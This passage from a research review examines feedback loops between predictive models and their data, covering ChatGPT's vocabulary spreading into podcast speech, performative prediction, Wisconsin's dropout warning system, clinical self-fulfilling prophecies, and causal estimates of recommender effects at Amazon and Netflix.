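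The study by Qiu and colleagues shows at most that a new model version affects what users write. It does not establish a feedback loop, because it does not show that users' earlier messages changed the new version in a way that caused the drop.

### ChatGPT's words in human speech

Word choice is easier to trace than belief. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more than people did. A rise in such words in writing may only mean that people are pasting in chatbot text. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words associated with AI became more common in news writing in 26 languages and less common in eight, but it does not establish whether journalists had adopted the words or used the tools. Unscripted speech largely avoids this ambiguity.

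Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) have since extended the data in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* to April 2026. They used software to exclude speech that sounded scripted, then analysed 824,634 podcast episodes. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They left out close synonyms and words that ChatGPT favours or avoids. They used the mix to estimate how often people would have said the word if ChatGPT had not appeared.

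Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its control estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). None of 100 comparison words departed as far from its own control in the same analysis. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. "Delve" did not become more common in sports podcasts.

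The researchers also tried 28 false release dates, each at least 18 months before ChatGPT came out. The favoured words showed almost no average change in trend after these dates. The estimated change was largest for a date in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's actual release. The delay fits gradual adoption, but it also leaves more time for other causes to act. The comparison words could also be a problem, because ChatGPT may have affected their use.

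An experiment with 496 people supports the causal claim. Each person played a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", randomly chosen. After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's word choice for a few minutes, and the podcasts suggest that something similar happened over months.

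*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a smaller effect in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. As a group, 20 words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no significant change. The rise in "delve" alone was not statistically significant. The study compares two periods of several years, so it can't separate ChatGPT's effect from earlier trends. The mix of speakers also changed, with Lex Fridman's show supplying about a fifth of the earlier words and nearly a third of the later ones.

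The speech studies therefore give good evidence that a model's output affects human language. But they don't establish a feedback loop, because they don't show that the change in speech affected a later model.

The history of "delve" hints at a different return link. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. By then, people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI, and OpenAI had made a newer model, GPT-4o, available for free. Newer models also produced the word less often. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. With GPT-4o they rose about 40-fold, and with GPT-5 they fell to 0.7 times the original level.

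Yakura and colleagues think that OpenAI reacted to the word's reputation. If so, the loop was balancing, because overuse led to complaints, which led to a model that used the word less. Their data show that the models changed but not why, so confirming this loop would require evidence from OpenAI about how it trained them.

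## When do recorded predictions reveal their own effect on outcomes?

An analyst can identify the effect of predictions on outcomes from recorded data if the predictions vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, or if the analyst knows enough about the form of the effect to separate it from other influences. Neither condition is common. For example, a lender may record each applicant's predicted risk and the loan's outcome, but the model calculated that risk from features that also affect repayment, so the two would be correlated even if nobody had acted on the prediction.

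### A model that changes its own data

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that at least one possible forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome has upper and lower limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps (recounted in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

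The machine learning version of the problem comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears when that model is in use, which is the result of the intervention do(model = θ). The performative risk is the model's average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

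Here Z is one case, with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the error on that case. Changing θ changes both the prediction and the outcome being predicted. Engineers usually respond by retraining, choosing the next model, θₜ₊₁, to minimize error on data from D(θₜ).

Under D(θ), both the features and the outcomes can change. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) deals with a narrower case, outcome performativity, in which a prediction about a person or item changes the outcome for that person or item.

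Suppose a video platform forecasts how many minutes people will watch each video, and gives videos with higher forecasts better positions. On average, people watch for 10 minutes plus half the forecast. The first forecast is 0, so they watch for 10 minutes. Engineers retrain the model each month on the latest average, so the next forecast is 10 and people watch for 15 minutes. The forecast then rises to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approaches 20. At 20 it is correct, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20, and retraining no longer changes it.

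A model that retraining leaves unchanged is performatively stable. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and the data shift by less than γ/β for each unit of change in the model's settings. Here γ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β measures how much its slope responds to a change in the data. In the video example, with squared error, the shift is 0.5 and the limit is 1, so retraining converges.

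A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. In the video example, the stable forecast is also optimal if the forecast changes the average viewing time but not the spread around it. The stable and optimal models differ in an example from Perdomo and colleagues, in which a model predicts the flip of a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

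If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time when X is 1, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true figure is 77%, but its squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and either can lower a model's error.

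They also compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data such a model produces never contradict it. This is a problem for anyone looking for feedback. Once the video forecast reaches 20, the log contains a steady, accurate forecast, even though the forecast itself causes half of the viewing time.

### One series with two explanations

Even before the viewing times settle, the video log can be explained without feedback. Viewing times of 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 minutes could come from a new platform whose audience is growing more slowly each month. Monthly retraining would still produce forecasts of 10, 15 and 17.5, so the log would be identical to one in which the forecasts affected viewing.

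Under the first explanation, two successive updates are enough to measure the feedback. The forecast rose by 5 and then by 2.5, and dividing the second rise by the first gives the true feedback strength of 0.5. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves a general version of this result for models in which the expected outcome depends linearly on the prediction. Under the second explanation, the same division gives 0.5 although the true strength is zero. The paper shows that the method fails if the environment drifts between updates.

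Perdomo and colleagues' framework assumes there is no such drift, because D(θ) has to be the same whenever the model is in use. Engineers could test this assumption by publishing the forecast of 15 for a second month. Viewing would stay at 17.5 minutes if the forecast were the cause and rise to 18.75 if the audience were growing.

Retraining also carries sampling error from one month to the next. Suppose the platform records 400 viewings a month, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so each monthly average has a standard error of 0.5 minutes. If one month's average is too high by chance, the next forecast is too high, and half of that error enters the following month's viewing. The forecast's variance is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... times the variance of a single month's average, which raises its standard error to about 0.58 minutes. With a feedback strength of 0.9, it would be about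 1.15 minutes.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a central limit theorem for this process, which gives confidence regions for a model after any number of retrainings. Calculating these regions requires an estimate of how strongly each model depends on the one before. The method gets this estimate by collecting extra data under slightly altered versions of the model, for example by charging slightly different prices in different local markets, so data from ordinary use are not enough. The theory also assumes that D(θ) stays fixed, so if the audience is growing, the confidence region could be small but centred on the wrong value.

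### What retraining selects for

Even when predictions strongly affect outcomes, forecasts can still reflect differences that don't depend on the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* divides the expected outcome into a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and a part proportional to the prediction. In the video example, the stable signal is 10 minutes. If a second video has a stable signal of 5 minutes, the two forecasts settle at 20 and 10 minutes, keeping the two-to-one ratio of the signals.

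With a feedback strength of 1.5, both forecasts would grow without limit. Engineers can prevent this with regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty weight of 1, the forecasts settle at 10 / (1 + 1 − 1.5) = 20 and 5 / (1 + 1 − 1.5) = 10. The paper concludes that repeated retraining recovers the ranking by stable signal, but not the absolute numbers, even if the platform's ranking accounts for 90% of a click and the item's quality for 10%.

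That conclusion relies on the feedback being equally strong for every item. The paper also gives a formula for unequal feedback without a penalty, in which each forecast settles at its signal divided by 1 minus its feedback strength. The forecast for a video with a signal of 10 and feedback of 0.2 settles at 12.5. For a video with a signal of 8 and feedback of 0.5, it settles at 16, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher. Analysts therefore have to measure the feedback for different kinds of item to know whether a ranking reflects quality.

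### Using the prediction as an input

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when a log can show what would have happened under a different prediction. The quantity they want is:

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

The quantity to estimate is the average outcome Y for cases with features x if the system publishes the prediction ŷ. One method is to train a second model that predicts Y from both x and the first model's prediction ŷ.

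The log must therefore contain the predictions. With only features and outcomes, the analyst would learn a relationship that changes with each new model. Suppose each extra minute in a video's forecast adds half a minute of viewing time, and a new model's forecast for a video is 6 minutes higher than the old one's. A model trained on the old features and outcomes will then underestimate the video's viewing time under the new model by 3 minutes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that some error of this kind is inevitable unless predictions have no effect or the old and new models agree.

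Recording the predictions is still not enough if they are a fixed function of the features, as with the recommender that set exposure by an exact formula. Suppose people watch 0.3 minutes for each minute of a video's length, plus half the forecast, and the platform always forecasts 0.6 minutes per minute of length. A 20-minute video then has a forecast of 12 minutes, and people watch it for 6 + 6 = 12 minutes. At least three explanations fit every record, but they disagree about what would happen if a new model forecast 16 minutes:

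| Explanation | Viewing time with a forecast of 12 | Viewing time with a forecast of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast has no effect | 12 | 12 |
| Half of the forecast passes into viewing time (true) | 12 | 14 |
| Viewing time always equals the forecast | 12 | 16 |

On this platform, no 20-minute video ever has a forecast of 16. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the effect of any such deterministic prediction cannot be identified without further assumptions. They also simulated the problem with US census data on income. The second model attributed the whole outcome to the first model's prediction, and when the first model changed, the second did worse than a model that had ignored predictions.

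Random variation in the published predictions makes it possible to identify their effect on outcomes. Some organisations add random noise to their outputs to protect privacy, which creates this variation without an experiment. The noise has to be large enough to produce the predictions of interest. If it never moves a forecast by more than 2 minutes, the log contains no information about the effect of a 16-minute forecast for the 20-minute video. Within the range the noise covers, a small amount can be enough, as it was in simulations with 200,000 records. In lending, random predictions would mean random interest rates, which regulation makes unlikely.

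The effect is also identifiable if the prediction is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect on the outcome. Suppose the platform's forecast is 0.6x + 0.01x², where x is the video's length, and viewing time is still 0.3x plus half the forecast. Logged viewing time is then 0.6x + 0.005x². If length by itself has only a linear effect, the x² term must come from the forecast, and dividing 0.005 by 0.01 gives the correct effect of 0.5.

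The estimate of 0.5 depends on the assumption that viewing time would follow a straight line without the forecasts. If viewing time instead followed the curve 0.6x + 0.005x² and forecasts had no effect, the log would be the same and the analyst would still calculate 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that modern models are often complex enough to meet their condition. But the condition also concerns how people behave without the prediction, which the analyst cannot observe in the log.

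The third condition applies to predictions that come in categories, and uses the same idea as comparing search results just below and just above a promotion cutoff. If a platform labels every video above a certain score "recommended", a jump in viewing time at that score is probably due to the label. If the label adds the same amount of viewing time to every video, the jump equals the label's effect at every score, not only near the cutoff.

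All three results assume that predictions don't change the features, and that a prediction about one case doesn't affect another case. The second assumption is doubtful for videos that compete for the same places on a page. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise using such estimates for small updates, because errors grow as the new model differs more from the old one.

### A cutoff in Wisconsin schools

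Wisconsin's education department used risk categories of this kind in its Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023. Each year the system estimated every middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 features such as test scores and family income. It assigned each student to a low, moderate or high risk category. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first.

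Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, analysed records of about 215,000 eighth-graders. The warning system ranked students well by risk. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. But warnings are meant to bring help that makes students more likely to graduate, and these figures do not show how many high-risk students would have graduated without the label.

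To estimate the label's effect, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each student's score and applied the high-risk label if the result was below 0.785, so the cutoff was a score of about 0.755. Students just above and just below it had almost the same predicted chance of graduating but different labels. The researchers fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side, using students within 0.01 of the cutoff, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. They did the same at the cutoff between low and moderate risk. They included only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

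| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both intervals include zero. The researchers also report a 75% interval for the high-risk label, from 0.8 to 8.7 points. This interval excludes zero, but that would happen about one time in four even if the label had no effect. Despite the size of the database, few students were close enough to the cutoff to be useful. A study with a good chance of detecting an effect of 5 points would need roughly four times as many students near the cutoff.

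The estimate also applies only near the cutoff, and it doesn't show whether schools ignored the label or gave help that didn't work. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), no one systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools elsewhere in the Midwest, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

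Students at every level of risk did better than their scores predicted, which could mislead an analyst who had no cutoff to use. Successful help would produce this pattern, but so would a badly calibrated model. In Wisconsin, the gap looks too large for the labels to explain, since about 80% of White students with scores around 0.35 graduated on time.

The link from outcomes back to later predictions is better documented. Each year, the department trained new models on the five latest cohorts with available graduation results. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and the system had already scored three of those five cohorts. If the high-risk label helped students graduate, the new training data would show similar students usually graduating, and the new model would label fewer of them high-risk. This would be a balancing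 loop with a delay of at least five years, and students would gradually lose the help that had worked. Since the label's effect on graduation is uncertain, the evidence does not establish a closed loop.

### Clinical models that look accurate

In medicine, researchers often judge a prediction model by its AUC. For a model that predicts death, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it does not change if every predicted risk rises but the order stays the same.

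Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a feedback loop in which a model's errors change the data used to update it. They used 31,269 intensive care records from a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients in these records had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the record to a death, as if the doctor had withdrawn treatment. They then updated the model with the altered records.

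A logistic regression model began with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it flagged one in five survivors. Over 50 updates, this rate kept rising while the AUC stayed almost flat. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the loop was visible in the AUC, which fell so far that a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one retrained every year.

A hospital would struggle to detect the rising false positive rate. Adam and colleagues measured it on records that the loop had not altered, but in a real hospital a false alarm that led to a death would count as a correct prediction. After each update, they also reset the model's threshold to give a 20% false positive rate on the training records, so anyone who checked only those records would have seen no change. To detect the rise, the hospital would need outcomes that the model had not influenced,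 such as those of patients treated before its release.

The researchers also propose a test that works with ordinary records. It compares the share of deaths the model predicted before doctors began using it with the share it predicted afterward. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model, and it flags 70 of them and 180 of the 900 survivors. Before deployment, it predicts 70% of deaths. If doctors then withdrew treatment from those 180 patients and they all died, the model would have predicted 250 of 280 deaths, or 89%.

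In the simulations, this test needed between 20 and 440 new records to detect the loop. Real loops would probably be harder to detect, because most false alarms do not kill patients and Adam and colleagues describe their scenario as a worst case. The test also compares records over time, so a change in the mix of patients could produce the same increase.

A model can do harm even if it is never retrained and its predictions do not get worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that wants to give fewer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre uses a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with a good outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre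 withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

In a hypothetical example, half of the patients have fast-growing tumours. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Without treatment, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours drops to 25%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, so its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68, while overall survival falls from 50% to 42.5%.

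A rise in AUC can also be good news. van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change means in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
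| Low-risk patients | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. The first row covers new preventive care, such as follow-up that keeps high-risk patients from returning to hospital. If this care works, high-risk patients become harder to tell apart from the others, which lowers the AUC. A hospital that watched only the AUC might then abandon a helpful model.

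Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. If a model is calibrated on both the historical records and the records made after deployment, then either doctors treated patients as they had before, or the changes in treatment did not affect the outcome. A useful model should therefore lose its calibration after deployment, although a change in the patients could have the same effect. To find out whether a model helps, they recommend a trial that gives it to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

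In the radiotherapy example, the model's effect on survival becomes part of a feedback loop if the centre trains the next model on the new records. That model predicts a 25% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, instead of 40%, which gives doctors another reason not to treat them. From then on the predictions match the outcomes and retraining changes nothing, so the model is performatively stable. The new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours whose survival could reveal the mistake.

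## How much of a recommender's data has the recommender itself produced?

A recommender's log mixes choices people would have made anyway with choices they made because of a recommendation. The most credible estimates of the split come from studies that used outside variation in what people saw. On Amazon in 2013 and 2014, about three quarters of the clicks on one common type of recommendation would probably have happened without it. On Netflix in 2025, recommending a title appears to have caused nearly half of its viewing among the people who received the recommendation. Estimates based only on a table of ratings depend heavily on assumptions.

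### How collaborative filtering feeds on itself

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a person based on other people's choices. A common version treats two items as similar if the same people chose both. Suppose 100 people have watched film A, and 10 of them also found film B on their own. The system recommends B to the other 90, and 30 of them watch it. The next version learns from 40 people who watched both films, so it treats the films as much more alike and recommends B more widely. The recommender produced 30 of those 40 records, but nothing in the data identifies which ones.

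Researchers often look for two symptoms of this loop: consumption concentrates on popular items, and people's choices become less varied. Neither symptom proves a loop exists, because advertising, quality and word of mouth also concentrate sales. A recommender can also concentrate sales without any feedback. For example, if a shop shows every customer the same fixed list of staff picks, sales of those items will rise, but those sales won't change the list.

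Variety also depends on whether the analyst measures the range of each customer's purchases or the differences between customers. Suppose one customer buys only crime novels and another buys only romances. If a recommender persuades both to buy the same cookbook, each customer's purchases become more varied, but the two customers become more alike. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* reports a randomised field experiment at a large North American retailer. According to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), collaborative filtering had both effects there. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations changed sales, but a closed loop would also require the changed sales to alter later recommendations.

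### Separating ratings in a single snapshot

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate people's intrinsic ratings from those the recommender caused, using one table of ratings without dates. They accept that this is impossible without strong assumptions, and they make five:

1. The recommender predicts missing ratings from the observed ratings and the similarities between items. People accept some of its suggestions, their new ratings join the table, and the process repeats.
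2. An average probability of acceptance can stand in for the unknown record of which suggestions each person accepted.
3. The recommender barely changes each user's average rating or the overall size of each item's ratings. This allows the method to put intrinsic and observed ratings on the same scale.
4. A single number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the feedback, and each further trip around the loop multiplies the effect by α again.
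5. The effects shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

Let T be the table of intrinsic ratings and O the table of observed ratings, both after rescaling. The assumptions give this series:

O = T(I + αS + α²S² + α³S³ + ...), where S = TᵀT

S contains the similarities between items, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves T unchanged. The first term is people's intrinsic ratings. The second is the ratings that result from recommendations based on the first, and each later term adds the effect of one more round of recommendations and ratings.

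To reverse the process, the method uses singular value decomposition, which splits a table into separate patterns. One pattern might be that some people like action films and dislike romances. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures its strength. Under the five assumptions, the loop makes patterns stronger but doesn't otherwise change them. A pattern with intrinsic strength t has this observed strength:

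o = t + αt³ + α²t⁵ + ... = t / (1 − αt²)

Solving for t gives the formula that Sinha and colleagues use:

t = −1/(2αo) + √(1/(4α²o²) + 1/α)

With α = 1 and an observed value of 1, t = −0.5 + √1.25 = 0.618. Substituting this into the previous equation gives 0.618 / (1 − 0.382) = 1, which matches the observed value. The method therefore attributes 62% of the pattern's strength to intrinsic taste and 38% to the loop.

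The formula shrinks strong patterns much more than weak ones. With α still at 1, an observed value of 0.1 becomes 0.099, a cut of 1%, while an observed value of 10 becomes 0.95, a cut of 90%. It shrinks a strong pattern even if the pattern exists simply because many people share a taste. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for every real dataset, rather than estimating it from the data, because that value separates the two kinds of rating most sharply.

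The method then plots each item's recovered ratings against its observed ratings. If every pattern shrinks by the same proportion, the ratings change only in scale and the points lie on a straight line. The method classifies ratings far enough from the line as affected by the recommender, and a dataset's score is the share of such ratings.

| Dataset | What could influence people | Score |
|---|---|---|
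| Jester, two sets of joke ratings | No recommender, according to Sinha and colleagues | 0.049 and 0.039 |
| MusicLab, weak social influence | Songs shown without download counts | 0.107 |
| MusicLab, strong social influence | Songs shown with download counts | 0.151 |
| Netflix | Film and television recommendations | 0.266 |
| MovieLens, three sets of increasing size | Film recommendations | 0.283, 0.303 and 0.382 |

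This is the order one would expect if the method worked. The MusicLab comparison is the most convincing because both groups chose from 48 songs and each had about 7,000 people. But the method also flagged 11% of ratings in the group that saw neither recommendations nor download counts, so a score of 0.1 can occur with no feedback of either kind. Jester is also a doubtful baseline, since its data come from a project that used jokes to test a collaborative filtering algorithm.

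Sinha and colleagues think the MovieLens scores rise because the recommender's influence built up over time. But the three datasets also differ in two other ways, either of which could affect the score. Users had rated about 15% of possible user-film pairs in the smallest dataset, 6% in the middle one and 2% in the largest. The method also kept every pattern in the two smaller datasets but only the 1,500 strongest in the largest, which has 7,259 films.

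Shared tastes may also affect the score. Reviews of beer and wine scored between 0.15 and 0.22, while reviews of fine foods scored 0.12. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that drinkers respond to common features such as a beer's alcohol content. If so, the score rises when people agree about what they like, whether or not a recommender is involved.

The method identified recommended items well in simulated data, but the simulated recommender, like the method, relied on similarities between items. The test therefore shows that the method can undo roughly the kind of loop it assumes. On real data, the scores may help to rank similar datasets by the recommender's possible influence, but Netflix's score of 0.266 does not mean that recommendations produced 27% of its ratings. The scores also cannot reveal a runaway loop, because the method assumes that the recommender's effects are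 too small to dominate.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Researchers who can observe sudden changes in what people see need fewer assumptions about the recommender. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) studies the links that Amazon labels "Customers who bought this also bought". In one example, a shopper looking at winter gloves clicks on a recommended hat. Amazon could credit the recommender with that visit, but someone shopping for winter clothes might have searched for a hat anyway. The researchers call a click causal if the visit would not have happened without the recommendation, and a convenience click otherwise.

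To estimate the share of causal clicks, the researchers looked for products with a sudden jump in visitors. Such a jump exposes many extra people to the recommendations on that page, so it works as an instrument unless the same event also raises interest in the recommended products. For example, people who saw George Saunders promote a new book on television might also have searched for his older books. The researchers therefore kept only cases in which direct visits to the recommended products, through search or browsing, stayed fairly steady.

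Suppose a product usually gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations a day. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visits brought 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the 100 visits on a normal day would cause only 3 clicks, so the other 9 are probably convenience clicks.

The real data came from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their browsing records through an Internet Explorer toolbar. Over nine months, more than 4,000 products had a suitable jump in traffic, to at least five times the usual level. The estimated causal rate was about 3%, as in the example, and at most about a quarter of the recommendation clicks were causal.

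This estimate assumes that the extra visitors respond to recommendations as ordinary visitors do. If they came only to see the featured product, the true causal share could be higher. Products with jumps were also more popular than average, and e-books were over-represented. The method considers one product's recommendations at a time. If Amazon removed all its recommendations, shoppers would probably search more, so the effect of the whole system could be smaller.

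Recommendations of all types accounted for about 30% of product page visits. If the recommender caused a quarter of those visits, it produced roughly 8% of the traffic. Sharma and colleagues compare this estimate with a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. The match is encouraging, although the sites and their recommenders differed.

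To use more of the Amazon data, the same team (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016) later searched, in *Split-door criterion*, for 15-day periods in which visits to one product were statistically independent of direct visits to a product recommended on its page. In those periods, shared demand was probably not driving visits to both products, so the click-through rate could be treated as causal. The more than 7,000 cases that passed a strict test had an average click-through rate of 2.6%, compared with 9.6% for all pairs of products. Depending on the product category, between 50% and 80% of the clicks on recommendations would have happened anyway.

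This method assumes that anything affecting both visits to the first product and clicks on the recommendation also affects direct visits to the recommended product. Idle browsing could break this assumption. If more people follow links on Sundays without searching for anything, visits to the first product and recommendation clicks rise together while direct visits to the recommended product stay flat. The method would then overstate the causal rate. The second study used the same browsing records as the first, so it doesn't independently confirm the first study's findings.

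Both studies measure the link from recommendation to click. These recommendations are based on what customers buy, but the toolbar records did not reliably identify purchases. So the studies do not show how much of the purchase data behind the recommendations came from earlier recommendations.

### Incidental variation at Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, had much richer data, since all but one worked at Netflix and the other was a paid contractor. They modelled the daily viewing of about 2 million US users over 35 days in early 2025. Each day, a user could choose one of roughly 7,000 titles or nothing. In the model, a title's appeal is the sum of the user's taste, a bonus if Netflix recommends the title, and chance. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the home page.

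The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who are already likely to watch them. The researchers compared cases in which the recommender had similar information but made different recommendations. These differences arise partly because Netflix varies its recommendations at random to learn about users. Unlike the steerability estimate, which needs shocks to consumption, this approach uses variation in the recommendations. It works only if the model accounts for everything that guided the recommendations.

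The researchers then checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, more often and some other titles less often. The researchers measured what people did instead of watching the less visible titles. If those titles lost 100 views, one film might gain 5 of them, and in 40 cases people might watch nothing on Netflix. These shares, 5% and 40%, are called diversion ratios.

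The researchers fitted the model to a separate control group and used it to predict the diversion ratios in the eight experimental groups. The predicted and measured ratios had a correlation of 0.86, with an R² of 0.73. The estimated bonuses were also similar when they fitted the model to data from the randomised experiments. These results strongly support the model's account of how people switch between titles after modest changes to their recommendations.

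The main estimates involve much larger changes, in which a different system chooses all the recommendations:

| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in the chance that a user watches anything that day | Change in the concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, an older personalised method | −4% | +37.5% |

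Concentration here is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, so it rises when a few titles attract most of the viewing. The experiment did not test any of these replacements, and its changes were only about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, so the estimates in the table are less certain than the diversion ratios.

The first row shows that concentration is an unreliable symptom. According to the model, viewing would be almost as concentrated if Netflix recommended titles at random, so most of the concentration in the log is not a sign of what the current recommender is doing.

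Zielnicki and colleagues also compared how likely people are to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the gap exists because Netflix chooses people who already like that kind of title. Another 7% is the effect that a recommendation would have on an average user, and 42% is the extra effect on the people Netflix chooses, so recommendations account for 49% of the gap. Since few average users watch a typical title without a recommendation, this implies that recommendations caused nearly half of recipients' viewing of recommended titles.

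That share is larger than the 16% in the table because it also counts views that would otherwise have gone to other titles. These views matter for the feedback loop because a recommender learns from which title a person watches, not only whether they watch anything.

The 42% figure depends partly on the form of the model, which gives every user the same bonus for a given title and position. A bonus that doubles the odds of watching raises a 1% probability to about 2% and a 10% probability to about 18%. The model's estimated effects therefore tend to be larger among people who already like a title. Zielnicki and colleagues warn that the model does not capture differences in how responsive people are to recommendations.

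The model also infers taste from viewing history, which earlier recommendations helped to create. Suppose a recommendation leads someone to their first crime drama in January, and they come to like the genre. If they look for another in March, the model attributes that choice to taste. The study therefore measures the immediate effect of recommendations but not the accumulated influence of earlier ones.

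### When the log omits what the recommender knew

Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, argue that ordinary engineering creates hidden confounders in a company's own logs, even though its recommender can only use information that the company has. This happens when one model uses a feature to choose recommendations and engineers then train another model on the resulting log without that feature.

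For example, suppose half of a shop's visitors are parents. Parents click on a toy 10% of the time and everyone else clicks on it 1% of the time, while both groups click on a book 6% of the time. If the shop had to recommend one item to everyone, the book would be better, with a click-through rate of 6% against 5.5% for the toy. The current model's inputs include whether a visitor is a parent. It shows the toy to 90% of parents and 10% of other visitors, and shows the book to the rest.

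In the log, the toy has a click-through rate of 9.1% and the book has 6%. If engineers simplify the next model by removing the information about parents, it will rate the toy above the book for everyone. Once that model is live, the toy's click-through rate will drop to 5.5%. Every click in the log is accurate, but the old recommender's choices of what to show made the new model's estimates wrong.

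Merkov and colleagues simulated a similar change. The click-through rate fell on the day the simpler model went live and recovered the next day, because each model trained only on the previous day's log. The problem lasted longer in a simulated A/B test where a simple and a complex model trained on a shared log, which is a form of interference between test groups. It can also arise when separate teams predict clicks and sales using different features. Although the paper's title includes the word "pervasive", the researchers relied on arguments and simulations and did not measure how often real systems have this problem.

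Athey and colleagues calculate weights from recorded selection probabilities. These weights would correct the toy's estimated click-through rate to 5.5%, even if the log didn't record who was a parent. They wouldn't help if the shop had never shown the toy to people without children.

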